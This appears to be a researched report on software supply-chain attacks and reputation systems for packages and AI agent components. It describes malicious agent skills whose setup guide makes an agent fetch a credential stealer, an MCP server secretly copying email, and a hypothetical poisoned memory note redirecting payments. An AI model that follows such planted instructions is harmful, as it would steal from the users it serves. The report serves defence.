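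Criminals used a similar delay that July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills. The copies appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup guide with a command that downloaded a program to steal passwords and access keys. An agent would open the guide only when Paperclip needed installing, so someone who read just the main file would have missed the command.

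The skills stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then skills.sh showed 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity, which launched its own scanning service that week, warns that the total includes repeated installs across related skills and that the number of victims is unknown.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills lasted 22 days. This may be partly because the packages contained the stealing program, while the skills only fetched it. PyPI also had outsiders who routinely scanned new uploads and a fast way for them to report what they found.

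### A deleted package: left-pad

One of npm's best-known failures was caused by deleted packages rather than malware. In March 2016 npm took the package name "kik" from the developer Azer Koçulu, against his wishes, and gave it to the messaging company Kik. He responded by deleting more than 250 of his packages. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and their installations began to fail within minutes. npm restored left-pad about two and a half hours later.

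npm then restricted deletion. After 24 hours, a publisher had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if removal would break other packages. The rule protects users from an angry publisher, but it also means that an honest publisher who discovers a serious mistake may have to wait for staff to remove the package.

### New maintainers with bad intent

In 2018 Dominic Tarr, who no longer used his npm package event-stream, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The package had roughly two million downloads a week. The volunteer made event-stream depend on a second package, and on 5 October released a version of the second package containing code to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The code did nothing in other programs, which helps explain why nobody reported it until 20 November. npm removed the malicious package but did not ban maintainers from handing over projects.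 A ban would be hard to justify, because most handovers are honest and an unpaid maintainer has to be able to quit.

The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, took more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it five weeks later while investigating why logins took half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any stable ones.

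No single registry controlled xz, so the backdoor did not lead to a central rule change. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public repository, and some distributions have since moved towards building from the repository instead. This makes it harder to hide code in a release, but it would not stop a trusted maintainer from putting the whole backdoor in the repository.

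### Stolen accounts and self-spreading code

Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit npm in September 2025, spread through other people's accounts, so the attacker did not have to spend time building trust. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for npm tokens and other keys, then used the tokens to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. Anyone who installed those versions could spread the worm further.

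GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September, within about a day of the first known infected release. It says it removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that a second wave brought the total above 1,000 packages and exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories.

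GitHub announced that npm would accept releases only through two-factor login, tokens that expire after seven days, or trusted publishing. Attacks continued while it gradually introduced the changes. The table's details come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, Unit 42, Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

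| 2026 | Packages hit | How the attackers got in | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | LiteLLM and telnyx, on PyPI | A token exposed through a compromised security scanner, Trivy | 119,000 downloads of the bad LiteLLM releases |
| 11 May | TanStack, Mistral AI and others | Hijacked build workflows | Over 170 packages on npm and PyPI |
| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud packages | An employee's GitHub account | At least 32 packages |
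| 4 August | Keyv, Cacheable and others | GitHub accounts tied to the libraries | 2,225 versions |

News reports of the August attack, also called ChainDrop, give different totals. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the packages' normal monthly installs, which far exceed the number of people who installed an infected version.

Attackers have also adjusted to the reforms. GitGuardian reports that they began publishing with short-lived logins and attestations after registries encouraged honest maintainers to do so. Old malware sometimes gets through too. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September a worm payload researchers had already documented passed npm's malware scan. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight npm packages that began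 in August 2023 and was discovered only this autumn. The packages averaged 5,000 downloads each, so few people could have noticed.

### Fixed versions and content hashes

Many projects accept a range of versions of a dependency instead of one. In June 2026 an attacker used a stolen publisher account to add a new dependency, easy-day-js, to Mastra, a set of npm packages for building AI agents. The altered package accepted version 1.11.21 or any later compatible version (Microsoft, 2026), so npm fetched version 1.11.22, which contained the malware.

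A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including the packages those packages depend on. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A version number without a hash gives less protection, because publishers on PyPI can add files to an existing release. PyPI recently limited such additions to a release's first 14 days (Willison, 2026).

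The LiteLLM attack gives a rough measure of how many people pin their versions, meaning they install a chosen version rather than the latest one. LiteLLM, a library for calling different AI models, normally had about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 260,000 installs in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI removed the bad releases. The bad releases were downloaded about 119,000 times, and PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were taking the latest version. Most of the others were probably pinned to an older one.

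Someone still has to update a locked version when it turns out to have a security flaw. Locking a version also helps only if the harmful part is inside it. If a user had locked AIR's skill to an exact copy, that copy would still have contained the same link, and the agent would have followed it to the new page.

### Waiting before installing

Some installers can ignore any release younger than a set age, which gives others time to find any malware. Here is what a three-day wait would have done in some of the cases above. Each time runs from the malicious release to the first public report for event-stream and xz, to the public advisory for postmark-mcp, and to discovery or removal for the others.

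| Malicious release | Time until caught | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI package by the Paperclip attacker | under 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | 9 days | No |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 22 days | No |
| xz | 5 weeks | No |
| event-stream | 6½ weeks | No |

A short wait works well on registries with many active scanners, and one day would have been enough in the same three cases. Waiting helps much less when an attacker hides well or chooses a place that few people watch. Neither of the two agent components in the table would have been caught in time.

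One objection to waiting is that somebody has to install each release first. Willison describes waiting as a hope that someone else will spot the attack, and if everybody waited three days, malware that only reveals itself in use might be discovered three days later. The objection is weaker where researchers scan each upload without using it. But PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and some of those might have come later if the users had waited.

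Defaults matter because few people change them. According to Stephane Robert's blog, version 11 of pnpm waits 24 hours by default before installing a new release, while npm added a similar setting in February 2026 but left it off by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July. It exempts security updates, because delaying them would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

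### Two-factor login and install scripts

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, so a stolen password is no longer enough to publish a release. Attackers can still get past weaker second factors, such as one-time codes. In a 2025 phishing attack, developers typed their password and a one-time code into a fake site, which passed both on to PyPI. PyPI reports that four accounts were compromised this way, and the attacker uploaded two releases of a package called num2words. A hardware key would have stopped the attack because it checks the site's address before it responds.

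The evidence that the two-factor login requirement worked is suggestive at best. ReversingLabs, a security company, detected 891 cases of malware on PyPI in 2025, down 43% from 1,575 in 2024, according to Security Boulevard. But PyPI made other changes in those years, and attackers may have moved to npm, where ReversingLabs found 90% of the malicious activity. Most malware on PyPI also comes in new projects that attackers create from their own accounts, which two-factor login doesn't prevent.

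Attackers can also use tokens, which let a program publish without a person logging in. In July 2026, ten months after Shai-Hulud, npm began phasing out tokens that bypass two-factor login, according to Gooding (2026) in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. Since June, npm has also made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. GitHub says this gives the owner time to recover a stolen account.

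The same version of npm stopped packages from running scripts during installation unless the project allows them. GitHub (2026) had warned developers a month earlier because some legitimate packages need such scripts. The August worm still used an install script, presumably because many machines had an older npm. The change removes the easiest opportunity to attack, but malware can still run when someone uses the package. Skills have no equivalent setting, since an agent that follows a setup guide is doing what the user installed it to do.

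### Quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which is hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a milder step. An administrator marks the project as quarantined, which removes it from the index that installers read and prevents its owner from changing it. If the malware report proves wrong, the administrator restores the project. PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one, which had broken a rule against disguised code, so wrongful quarantine seems to have been rare.

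PyPI later allowed quarantine to start automatically when enough trusted researchers report a project. This happened with telnyx, 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report. Quarantining LiteLLM took 1 hour and 12 minutes, so automation was no faster in that comparison. Automation is more useful at night and on weekends, when there may be no administrator awake.

ClawHub's rule that three reports hide a skill is similar, but any three accounts can trigger it, even if one rival controls them all. PyPI's original proposal required a report from at least one trusted researcher and counted at most one report from ordinary users. The 2024 design hides every release of a project, so quarantining a popular package would cause a small version of the left-pad failure for people who need an older, safe release.

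### Advisories, blocklists and remote disabling

Removing a package from a registry does not affect the copies people have already installed. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm when Koi contacted him, but every installed copy of version 1.0.16 could keep forwarding email.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public advisory that programs can read, gives those users the name of the package, postmark-mcp, and the version in which the malicious code first appeared. A company can compare these advisories with a list of the software installed on its machines. This works only for those who keep such a list, and a hobbyist who set up one MCP server a few months ago probably doesn't.

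With a client blocklist, users don't have to check components themselves, because the program that runs the components downloads a list of bad ones and refuses to load them. With remote disabling, the program's maker can also remove a component from users' machines. Google did this in 2011 after people had downloaded dozens of malicious apps to about 260,000 Android phones.

A mistaken recall can also affect many users at once. In February 2025 Microsoft pulled two colour themes for VS Code with nearly nine million installs, and the editor removed them from users' machines. Microsoft later decided that the themes were not malicious, apologised and restored them. Losing a colour theme is a nuisance, but suddenly losing a component that files a company's invoices could cost money. Disabling the component while keeping its files and settings would make a mistake easier to reverse.

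### Why agent components are harder to recall

Package recalls depend on stable names and versions. People copy, rename and edit skills, so a recall may miss most of the copies. Hoppe found AIR's test skill still publicly available on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. In the Paperclip case, Zenity warned that the instructions might remain in other repositories, in catalogues that had copied them and on users' machines. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users also have to remove the installed skills themselves.

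Remote servers have no installed copies to recall, so an honest operator like Larkfield can fix a bug in its remote ledger-lookup for every customer with one repair. But if the operator is the problem, a registry can only hide the listing. Agents that already have the address will keep connecting until their own software blocks it, and the operator can move to another address. Customers also can't rely on a waiting period or lock file, because the code runs on someone else's machine.

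Many agents save notes for later sessions, and these may be the hardest thing to recall. Suppose a thief takes over Larkfield's account and releases a version of invoice-filer that tells the agent to remember a new bank account for one of the customer's suppliers. Larkfield recovers its account the next day, the marketplace deletes the bad version, and the customer installs a clean one. But the agent still has the note and uses it to pay the supplier's next bill. Scanning the folder again won't help, because nothing in it is malicious now.

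Expel reports that the worm of May 2026 added commands to the settings of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and of VS Code so that it would survive a restart. Sonatype advises victims of the August attack to remove the malware and anything it left behind before they cancel stolen credentials. If the malware is still running, it can steal the replacement credentials too.

Agent programs could make this easier by recording which components were loaded when the agent wrote each note or changed each setting. After a recall, the user could review or delete everything from the affected sessions. This would be crude, since a session may contain a month of useful notes, but without such a record the user would have to either wipe the agent's memory or trust all of it.

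### Who pays for the people

All of this depends on someone reading reports. In May 2023 PyPI stopped accepting new users and projects for a weekend because malware was arriving faster than its administrators could handle it, and several of them were on leave (TechRadar, *PyPl suspends new projects and user sign-ups following flood of malware*). That August it hired its first full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler. A year later PyPI (2024) reported that it had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours, and Socket relays Fiedler's account that malware that used to stay up for months now lasted hours or minutes. That is a large improvement for one hire, though the figures come from the person doing the work, and better reporting tools also helped.

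Fiedler was still the only full-time safety employee in 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. A few volunteer administrators and outside reporters help with the work. In 2025 they handled more than 2,000 malware reports, two thirds within four hours, and PyPI says the slowest took four days. Their workload is growing. PyPI gained about 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 360 a day, and by spring 2026 was getting 700 to 800 a day.

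GitHub reports that more than 30,000 packages are published on npm each day, hundreds of them malicious. Software scans every version, and a person confirms each detection before npm acts on it. GitHub says it does this because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers a day. Microsoft, which owns npm through GitHub, can pay for staff out of its other business. The MCP Registry's group of four has far fewer uploads to deal with.

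PyPI has no such owner. The Python Software Foundation, a charity that depends partly on sponsors, runs it. Alpha-Omega, a project funded by large technology companies, supports the posts of Fiedler and the foundation's other security developer, Seth Larson. An earlier grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, paid for a year's work on PyPI's system for reporting malware. Companies that install PyPI's packages millions of times a week don't have to pay for the service. If the grants ended, volunteers would have to handle the night and weekend reports again.

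## How reputation scores work and what limits them

Registry staff can look for malware, but they don't have time to use every component and see how well it works. Users learn this through ordinary use, and a reputation system combines their experiences into a score for the next user.

### Collecting reports and making honesty pay

A reputation system has to collect reports, combine them, and reward good conduct. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how the auction site did this in its early years. After a sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1. A seller's score was the number of users who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one.

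About half of buyers rated their finished sales, even though they gained nothing by doing so. Only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative. Raters can also report only what they notice. For example, the postmark-mcp server delivered its users' email as promised but also copied it to a stranger, so users had no reason to complain until somebody exposed the copying.

Sellers have a reason to behave well if buyers prefer good records, because a seller who cheats then loses a little on every later sale. Resnick and colleagues measured this preference using 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, prepared by a co-author who dealt in postcards and had an eBay score above 2,000. In each pair, one lot was randomly assigned to be listed under the dealer's established name and the other under one of seven new names. In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared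 with 56% of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more for lots listed under the established name, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%.

Because the draw was random, better goods can't explain the difference, but a personal following might explain some of it. People who had previously left the dealer feedback made up 24% of bidders on lots sold under the established name and 11% on the others, counted lot by lot.

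The team also planted one or two complaints against some of the new names and put 35 more pairs up for sale. The complaints had no measurable effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers looked only at the total score, which barely changed.

On a typical $15 lot, the premium was worth about $1.20. If a seller kept a buyer's $15, sent nothing, and ruined their reputation by doing so, the lost premiums would cancel out the gain after about 13 more sales. That should deter a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, but not someone who is about to leave or who can steal much more in a single sale. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

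Agent components make this problem worse. The publisher of a free skill has no premium to lose, and if the skill can reach a company's bank account, a single theft could be worth more than years of honest work.

### Averages and the beta score

Suppose a component has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones. Two simple scores are:

```
average = r / (r + s)
beta    = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)
```

Averaging reports ranks a component with one good report (100%) above one with 98 good reports and two bad ones (98%). The beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail derive from probability theory, corrects this by starting every component with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A component then scores 0.5 with no reports, 0.67 with a single good report, and 0.97 with 98 good reports and two bad ones. The imaginary reports are a prior, an assumption made before any evidence arrives, and they matter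 less as real reports accumulate.

Jøsang and Ismail also give older reports less weight. Suppose invoice-filer, the bookkeeping skill from earlier examples, gets 50 good reports and then five bad ones after an update. Its plain beta score is still 0.89. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score falls to 0.57. This weighting also helps offenders, since after 20 more good reports, the five bad ones together count for only half a report.

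Neither formula considers who wrote the reports. If Larkfield's staff posted 4,000 glowing ratings of invoice-filer, its beta score would be 0.9998.

### EigenTrust: weighting raters by their own standing

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a score for file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another and some of the files are fakes. A rating counts for more if the rater has a high score:

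```
t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p
```

- **C** is a table of who trusts whom. Its entry c_ij is the share of party i's trust that goes to party j. To find it, subtract i's bad dealings with j from the good ones, count any negative result as zero, and divide by i's total for all parties. The division stops a rater from gaining influence by claiming a million good dealings.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so that the formula adds up the trust each party receives.
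- **t** is the list of final scores, which add up to 1.
- **p** is a list of shares, also adding up to 1, that gives extra trust to parties chosen in advance, such as the network's founders.
- **a** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the total score comes from p.

Because t is on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

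In this example, three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have agents that buy services from each other. Ash has had one good dealing with Birch and one with Cedar, so it gives each half its trust. Birch has dealt only with Cedar, and Cedar only with Ash, so each gives all its trust to that one firm. Ash is the only pre-trusted party, and a is 0.2.

Ash starts at 1 and the others at 0. In the first round, Ash passes on 80% of its score, so Birch and Cedar get 0.4 each. Cedar has no score to pass on yet, so Ash gets only the 0.2 from p. In the second round, Ash gets 80% of Cedar's 0.4 plus 0.2 from p, or 0.52. Birch gets 0.08 from Ash. Cedar gets 0.08 from Ash and 0.32 from Birch, or 0.40. The scores settle at 0.47 for Ash, 0.19 for Birch and 0.34 for Cedar.

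Suppose a fraudster opens three accounts that rate only each other, in a ring. Accounts that one party runs but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. The table shows how the scores change, first if no honest firm trusts the fake accounts, and then if one of the fake accounts does a good job for Cedar and gets half of Cedar's trust.

| Situation | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Three fakes together |
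|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honest firm trusts the fakes; p favours Ash | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0% |
| No honest firm trusts the fakes; p is equal for all six accounts | 19% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| Cedar trusts one fake; p favours Ash | 28% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Cedar trusts one fake; no p (a = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When p favours Ash and no honest firm trusts the fakes, no trust enters the ring. When p gives every account equal weight, the fakes get half the trust simply because they are half the accounts, and 97 fakes among 100 accounts would get 97%. In the last row, trust enters the ring through Cedar, and the fakes never pass it back to an honest firm. When p favours Ash, however, a fifth of all trust returns to Ash each round, which limits the fakes to 40%. Opening thousands more fake accounts wouldn't raise that total, but fooling a second firm could.

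The choice of p therefore matters a great deal. Kamvar and colleagues warn that the method suffers if even one pre-trusted party belongs to the malicious group, and they suggest choosing very few such parties. On a skill marketplace, the operator would probably choose them, so users would still rely on the operator's judgement.

In the EigenTrust paper's simulations, about 87% of downloads were fakes when 40% of users were malicious and downloaders chose sources at random. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, close to the 5% that came from honest users' mistakes. The simulated networks had only about 100 users. Cleverer attackers also did better. In a different simulation, 28% of all downloads were fakes when malicious users sent genuine files half the time. Attackers needed even less effort when some of their accounts behaved well and used their standing to recommend the accounts that sent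 fakes.

Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that EigenTrust doesn't address, in which a user answers one in every 100 requests with a virus and the rest with the genuine file. They considered this a minor problem because people mostly used these networks to share music and films. Skills can run commands, so one bad copy in 100 could do serious damage, and its publisher would have a beta score near 0.98 even if every victim complained.

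### Why false identities are hard to exclude

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why a network without a trusted authority can't make each account prove that a separate party runs it.

One way to limit fake accounts is to give every account a task that uses up a computer's capacity, such as a hard puzzle. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 accounts. Everyone also has to do the task at the same time, or an attacker can finish it and repeat it under any number of new names. Simultaneous testing isn't possible in a marketplace that people can join on any day.

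If existing members vouch for new ones instead, and each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten fake accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get 100 fake accounts accepted if 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten.

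Douceur concludes that large networks need an authority to certify identities, although it can be indirect. The MCP Registry, for example, relies on the domain name system. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. Domains don't ensure this either, since anyone can buy several. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes a wide range of attacks on file-sharing networks to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

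### Which scoring rules resist false identities

Another approach is to tolerate fake accounts and choose a score they can't inflate. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that such a score can't be symmetric. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the accounts doesn't change it. An attacker could use fake accounts to copy the entire honest network, including its ratings. The copy of the most respected member would then have the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric score would have to rate the two equally.

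The plain average, the beta score and EigenTrust with an equal p are all symmetric. Favouring Ash in p breaks the symmetry, but a fraudster can still gain by opening a second account. Suppose the fraudster in the example has one account, which has done a good job for Cedar and rates nobody. When an account rates nobody, EigenTrust passes its trust to the pre-trusted parties, and the fraudster's account scores 12%. If the fraudster opens a second account and the two rate each other, the first rises to 22% and overtakes Cedar.

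A score based on maximum flow prevents this trick. It treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the number of good dealings, and calculates how much trust could flow from Ash to a given account. Two units can reach Cedar, one directly and one through Birch. Only one can reach the fraudster, because all the trust has to pass through the pipe from Cedar, which is one unit wide. Ratings between the fraudster's own accounts don't widen that pipe, so they can't raise the fraudster's score.

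Maximum flow has drawbacks too. It takes a lot of computation, according to computer scientist Jonathan Traupman. It also gives no single score to show on a marketplace page, because the result depends on where the flow starts. An honest newcomer with one customer looks the same as the fraudster. Each of the fraudster's accounts can still score one unit, so a search page could list dozens of them.

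Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many working systems rely on secret formulas, low stakes or outside information to spot bad users. Christiano proposes a system with a proven limit on the damage each malicious user can do, in which an honest user's worst-case loss doesn't grow with the size of the network. The motivating example is a game in which players do each other favours, which is quite different from a skill marketplace.

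### What free new names cost honest newcomers

Cheats can also escape a bad record when new accounts are easy to open. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this with a game in which strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Every player can see the history of every name.

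When names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except recent cheats, which is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. But if new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so the community can't treat newcomers the same as established members. The paper's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established members sometimes take advantage of them. A cheat who starts again under a new name then loses more than they gained by cheating.

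Honest newcomers face this penalty too, and it lowers the group's total score, because a pair in which one player cheats gets 1 point between them instead of 2. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new players replace them, the average score per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent. With 10% turnover, the average falls by about 5%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers. An established name must be worth enough more than a new one that its owner would lose by cheating and starting again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer points from newcomers to established members. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player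 would end cooperation for everyone.

On a marketplace, dues might mean a low place in search results, a longer review or a lower price. An honest student publishing a first skill would have to accept these dues because nobody can tell the student apart from hightower6eu using a new name.

### Four remedies and their prices

An **entry fee** makes each new name cost money. Friedman and Resnick describe a group in which rich members care about a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating would shut out the poor. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring effort instead, by making people read distorted text in an image. Software can now read such text, and a test that did exclude software would also exclude honest agents.

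A **deposit** is easier on honest publishers because they get it back. It deters theft only if the amount multiplied by the chance of losing it exceeds the gain. If a thief expects to make $10,000 and the marketplace catches half of all thieves, the deposit must be more than $20,000, which few hobbyists could afford. Somebody also has to decide who forfeits the money, which Friedman and Resnick consider a drawback compared with fees. A marketplace that kept forfeited deposits would profit from finding publishers guilty, so the money should go to victims or an outside party.

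**Proof of payment** limits ratings to people who bought something, so it can't be used for free skills. eBay had this rule, but Resnick and colleagues got around it by buying from their own accounts to plant the complaints. A seller who does the same gets the price back and loses only the marketplace's commission. At a 10% commission on a $20 sale, 4,000 false ratings would cost $8,000, which might be worth it for a popular paid tool. Giving more weight to ratings from larger purchases, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, makes fake ratings from small purchases less useful but also gives rich customers more influence.

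**Verifying the person** behind each account comes closest to what Douceur's result requires. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The public can then judge the pseudonym by its record without learning whose it is. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", where people collect an online identity in person. This works because nobody can be in two places at once, but attending is a lot to ask of someone who wants to publish one skill.

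A person who loses a permanent name through an honest mistake or a wrong decision can't start again. Criminals can also pay other people to lend their identities. Because one verified person can run thousands of agents, a marketplace would have to count ratings by owner instead of by agent, which requires a way to prove who owns each agent.

### When the agent changes but the name stays

All these scores assume that past conduct helps predict future conduct, which can be false even when an agent's owner stays the same. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) points out that a false identity can behave well at first and later do damage that outweighs its contributions. An agent's behaviour can also change without bad intent. Suppose Larkfield runs a bookkeeping agent with 98 good reports and two bad ones, then replaces its language model with a cheaper one. The agent keeps its name and its score of 0.97,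 but all 100 reports are about the old model.

A reputation score helps predict how well an agent will work, and it gives the agent's owner a reason to keep it working well. After the change of model, the score no longer predicts the agent's performance, but Larkfield still has a good name to lose, so it still has a reason to test the new model and fix mistakes. If Larkfield sells the agent, the software could work exactly as before, but the agent's reputation may not deter a new owner who plans to use its access to steal.

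Owners do sell reputations. An opinion piece in the Press Herald put the price of a verified social media account from 2009 at about $900. Banning such sales might not help, even if a marketplace could detect them. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well for as long as they hold it. The greater worry is what the new owner will do with the reputation, as the handover of event-stream showed.

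Marketplaces could keep separate records for the owner and for each version of the agent. A new version could inherit the old reports at a tenth of their weight rather than start from nothing, which would punish Larkfield for every improvement and discourage security fixes. Larkfield's agent would then start with a score of 0.90, and three bad reports in a row would lower it to 0.72. If the old reports kept their full weight, the same three bad reports would leave the score at 0.94, and few customers would notice. A new owner could inherit the version's record but would have to build a new owner record.

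This depends on the marketplace knowing about the change. It can see a new file, but a remote agent's operator can change the model or the prompt without telling anyone. Requiring operators to declare changes would help only if they are honest. To detect undeclared changes, the marketplace could repeat its tests from ordinary accounts, as directory owners could with connectors, and give old reports less weight when the answers change. Repeating the tests might reveal a weaker model, but probably not an owner who is waiting to rob a valuable customer.

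## How ratings and rankings are gamed in practice

In the last example, Larkfield's bookkeeping agent had 100 reports from real customers. ERC-8004, a public rating system for agents, holds hundreds of thousands of ratings, but few include evidence that the reviewer was a customer.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping records about agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single company controls. It started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and reached two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three registries:

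- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Any account can rate any agent except one it owns or operates.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a second party might repeat the task and stake money on its answer.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation, so a stranger choosing an agent had only the ratings to rely on.

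| To 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
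| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders or copies. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 of them, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these registrations are legitimate, since a few platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to customers. The 3%, 4% and 15% figures are based on services that owners declared, whether or not they worked. ASPERN, a company that tracks agents on blockchains, contacted 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November and got a successful response from 279.

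### Moving an average with one rating

The reputation registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants the average to be *T*. One more rating, *v\**, is enough:

```
v* = (n + 1)T − nm
```

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry accepts such a rating because the only limit on a rating's size is 10³⁸. A single rating can also raise an average. For example, a rating of 590 would lift an agent with ten ratings averaging 40 to an average of 90.

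Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but the attacker could post more ratings instead. The agent averaging 40 would need 50 ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 14 cents in fees on Base. Most real agents need far fewer. Among agents whose reviewers seemed to be scoring out of 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90.

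A median is harder to manipulate than an average, because the attacker has to post about as many ratings as the honest reviewers did. Even so, matching 1,552 honest ratings on Base would cost about $4.

There is little money to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

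The averages would mean little even if every reviewer were honest, because the registry sets no scale. Reviewers have used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue, so a perfect 5 from one reviewer lowers the average of an agent that another scored 95 out of 100.

### How the study flagged reviewers

An owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by opening a new account, sending it enough money for fees and posting the rating from there. That payment is public, so Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to whoever first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a funder.

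A shared funding source is suspicious, but it doesn't prove coordination. Many unrelated people get their first coins from the same few exchanges, and the paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges' accounts. A company that funds its customers' accounts would also make strangers look connected. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be well below the 90.6% reported for Base. On the other hand, the method misses cheats who fund each account from a different source.

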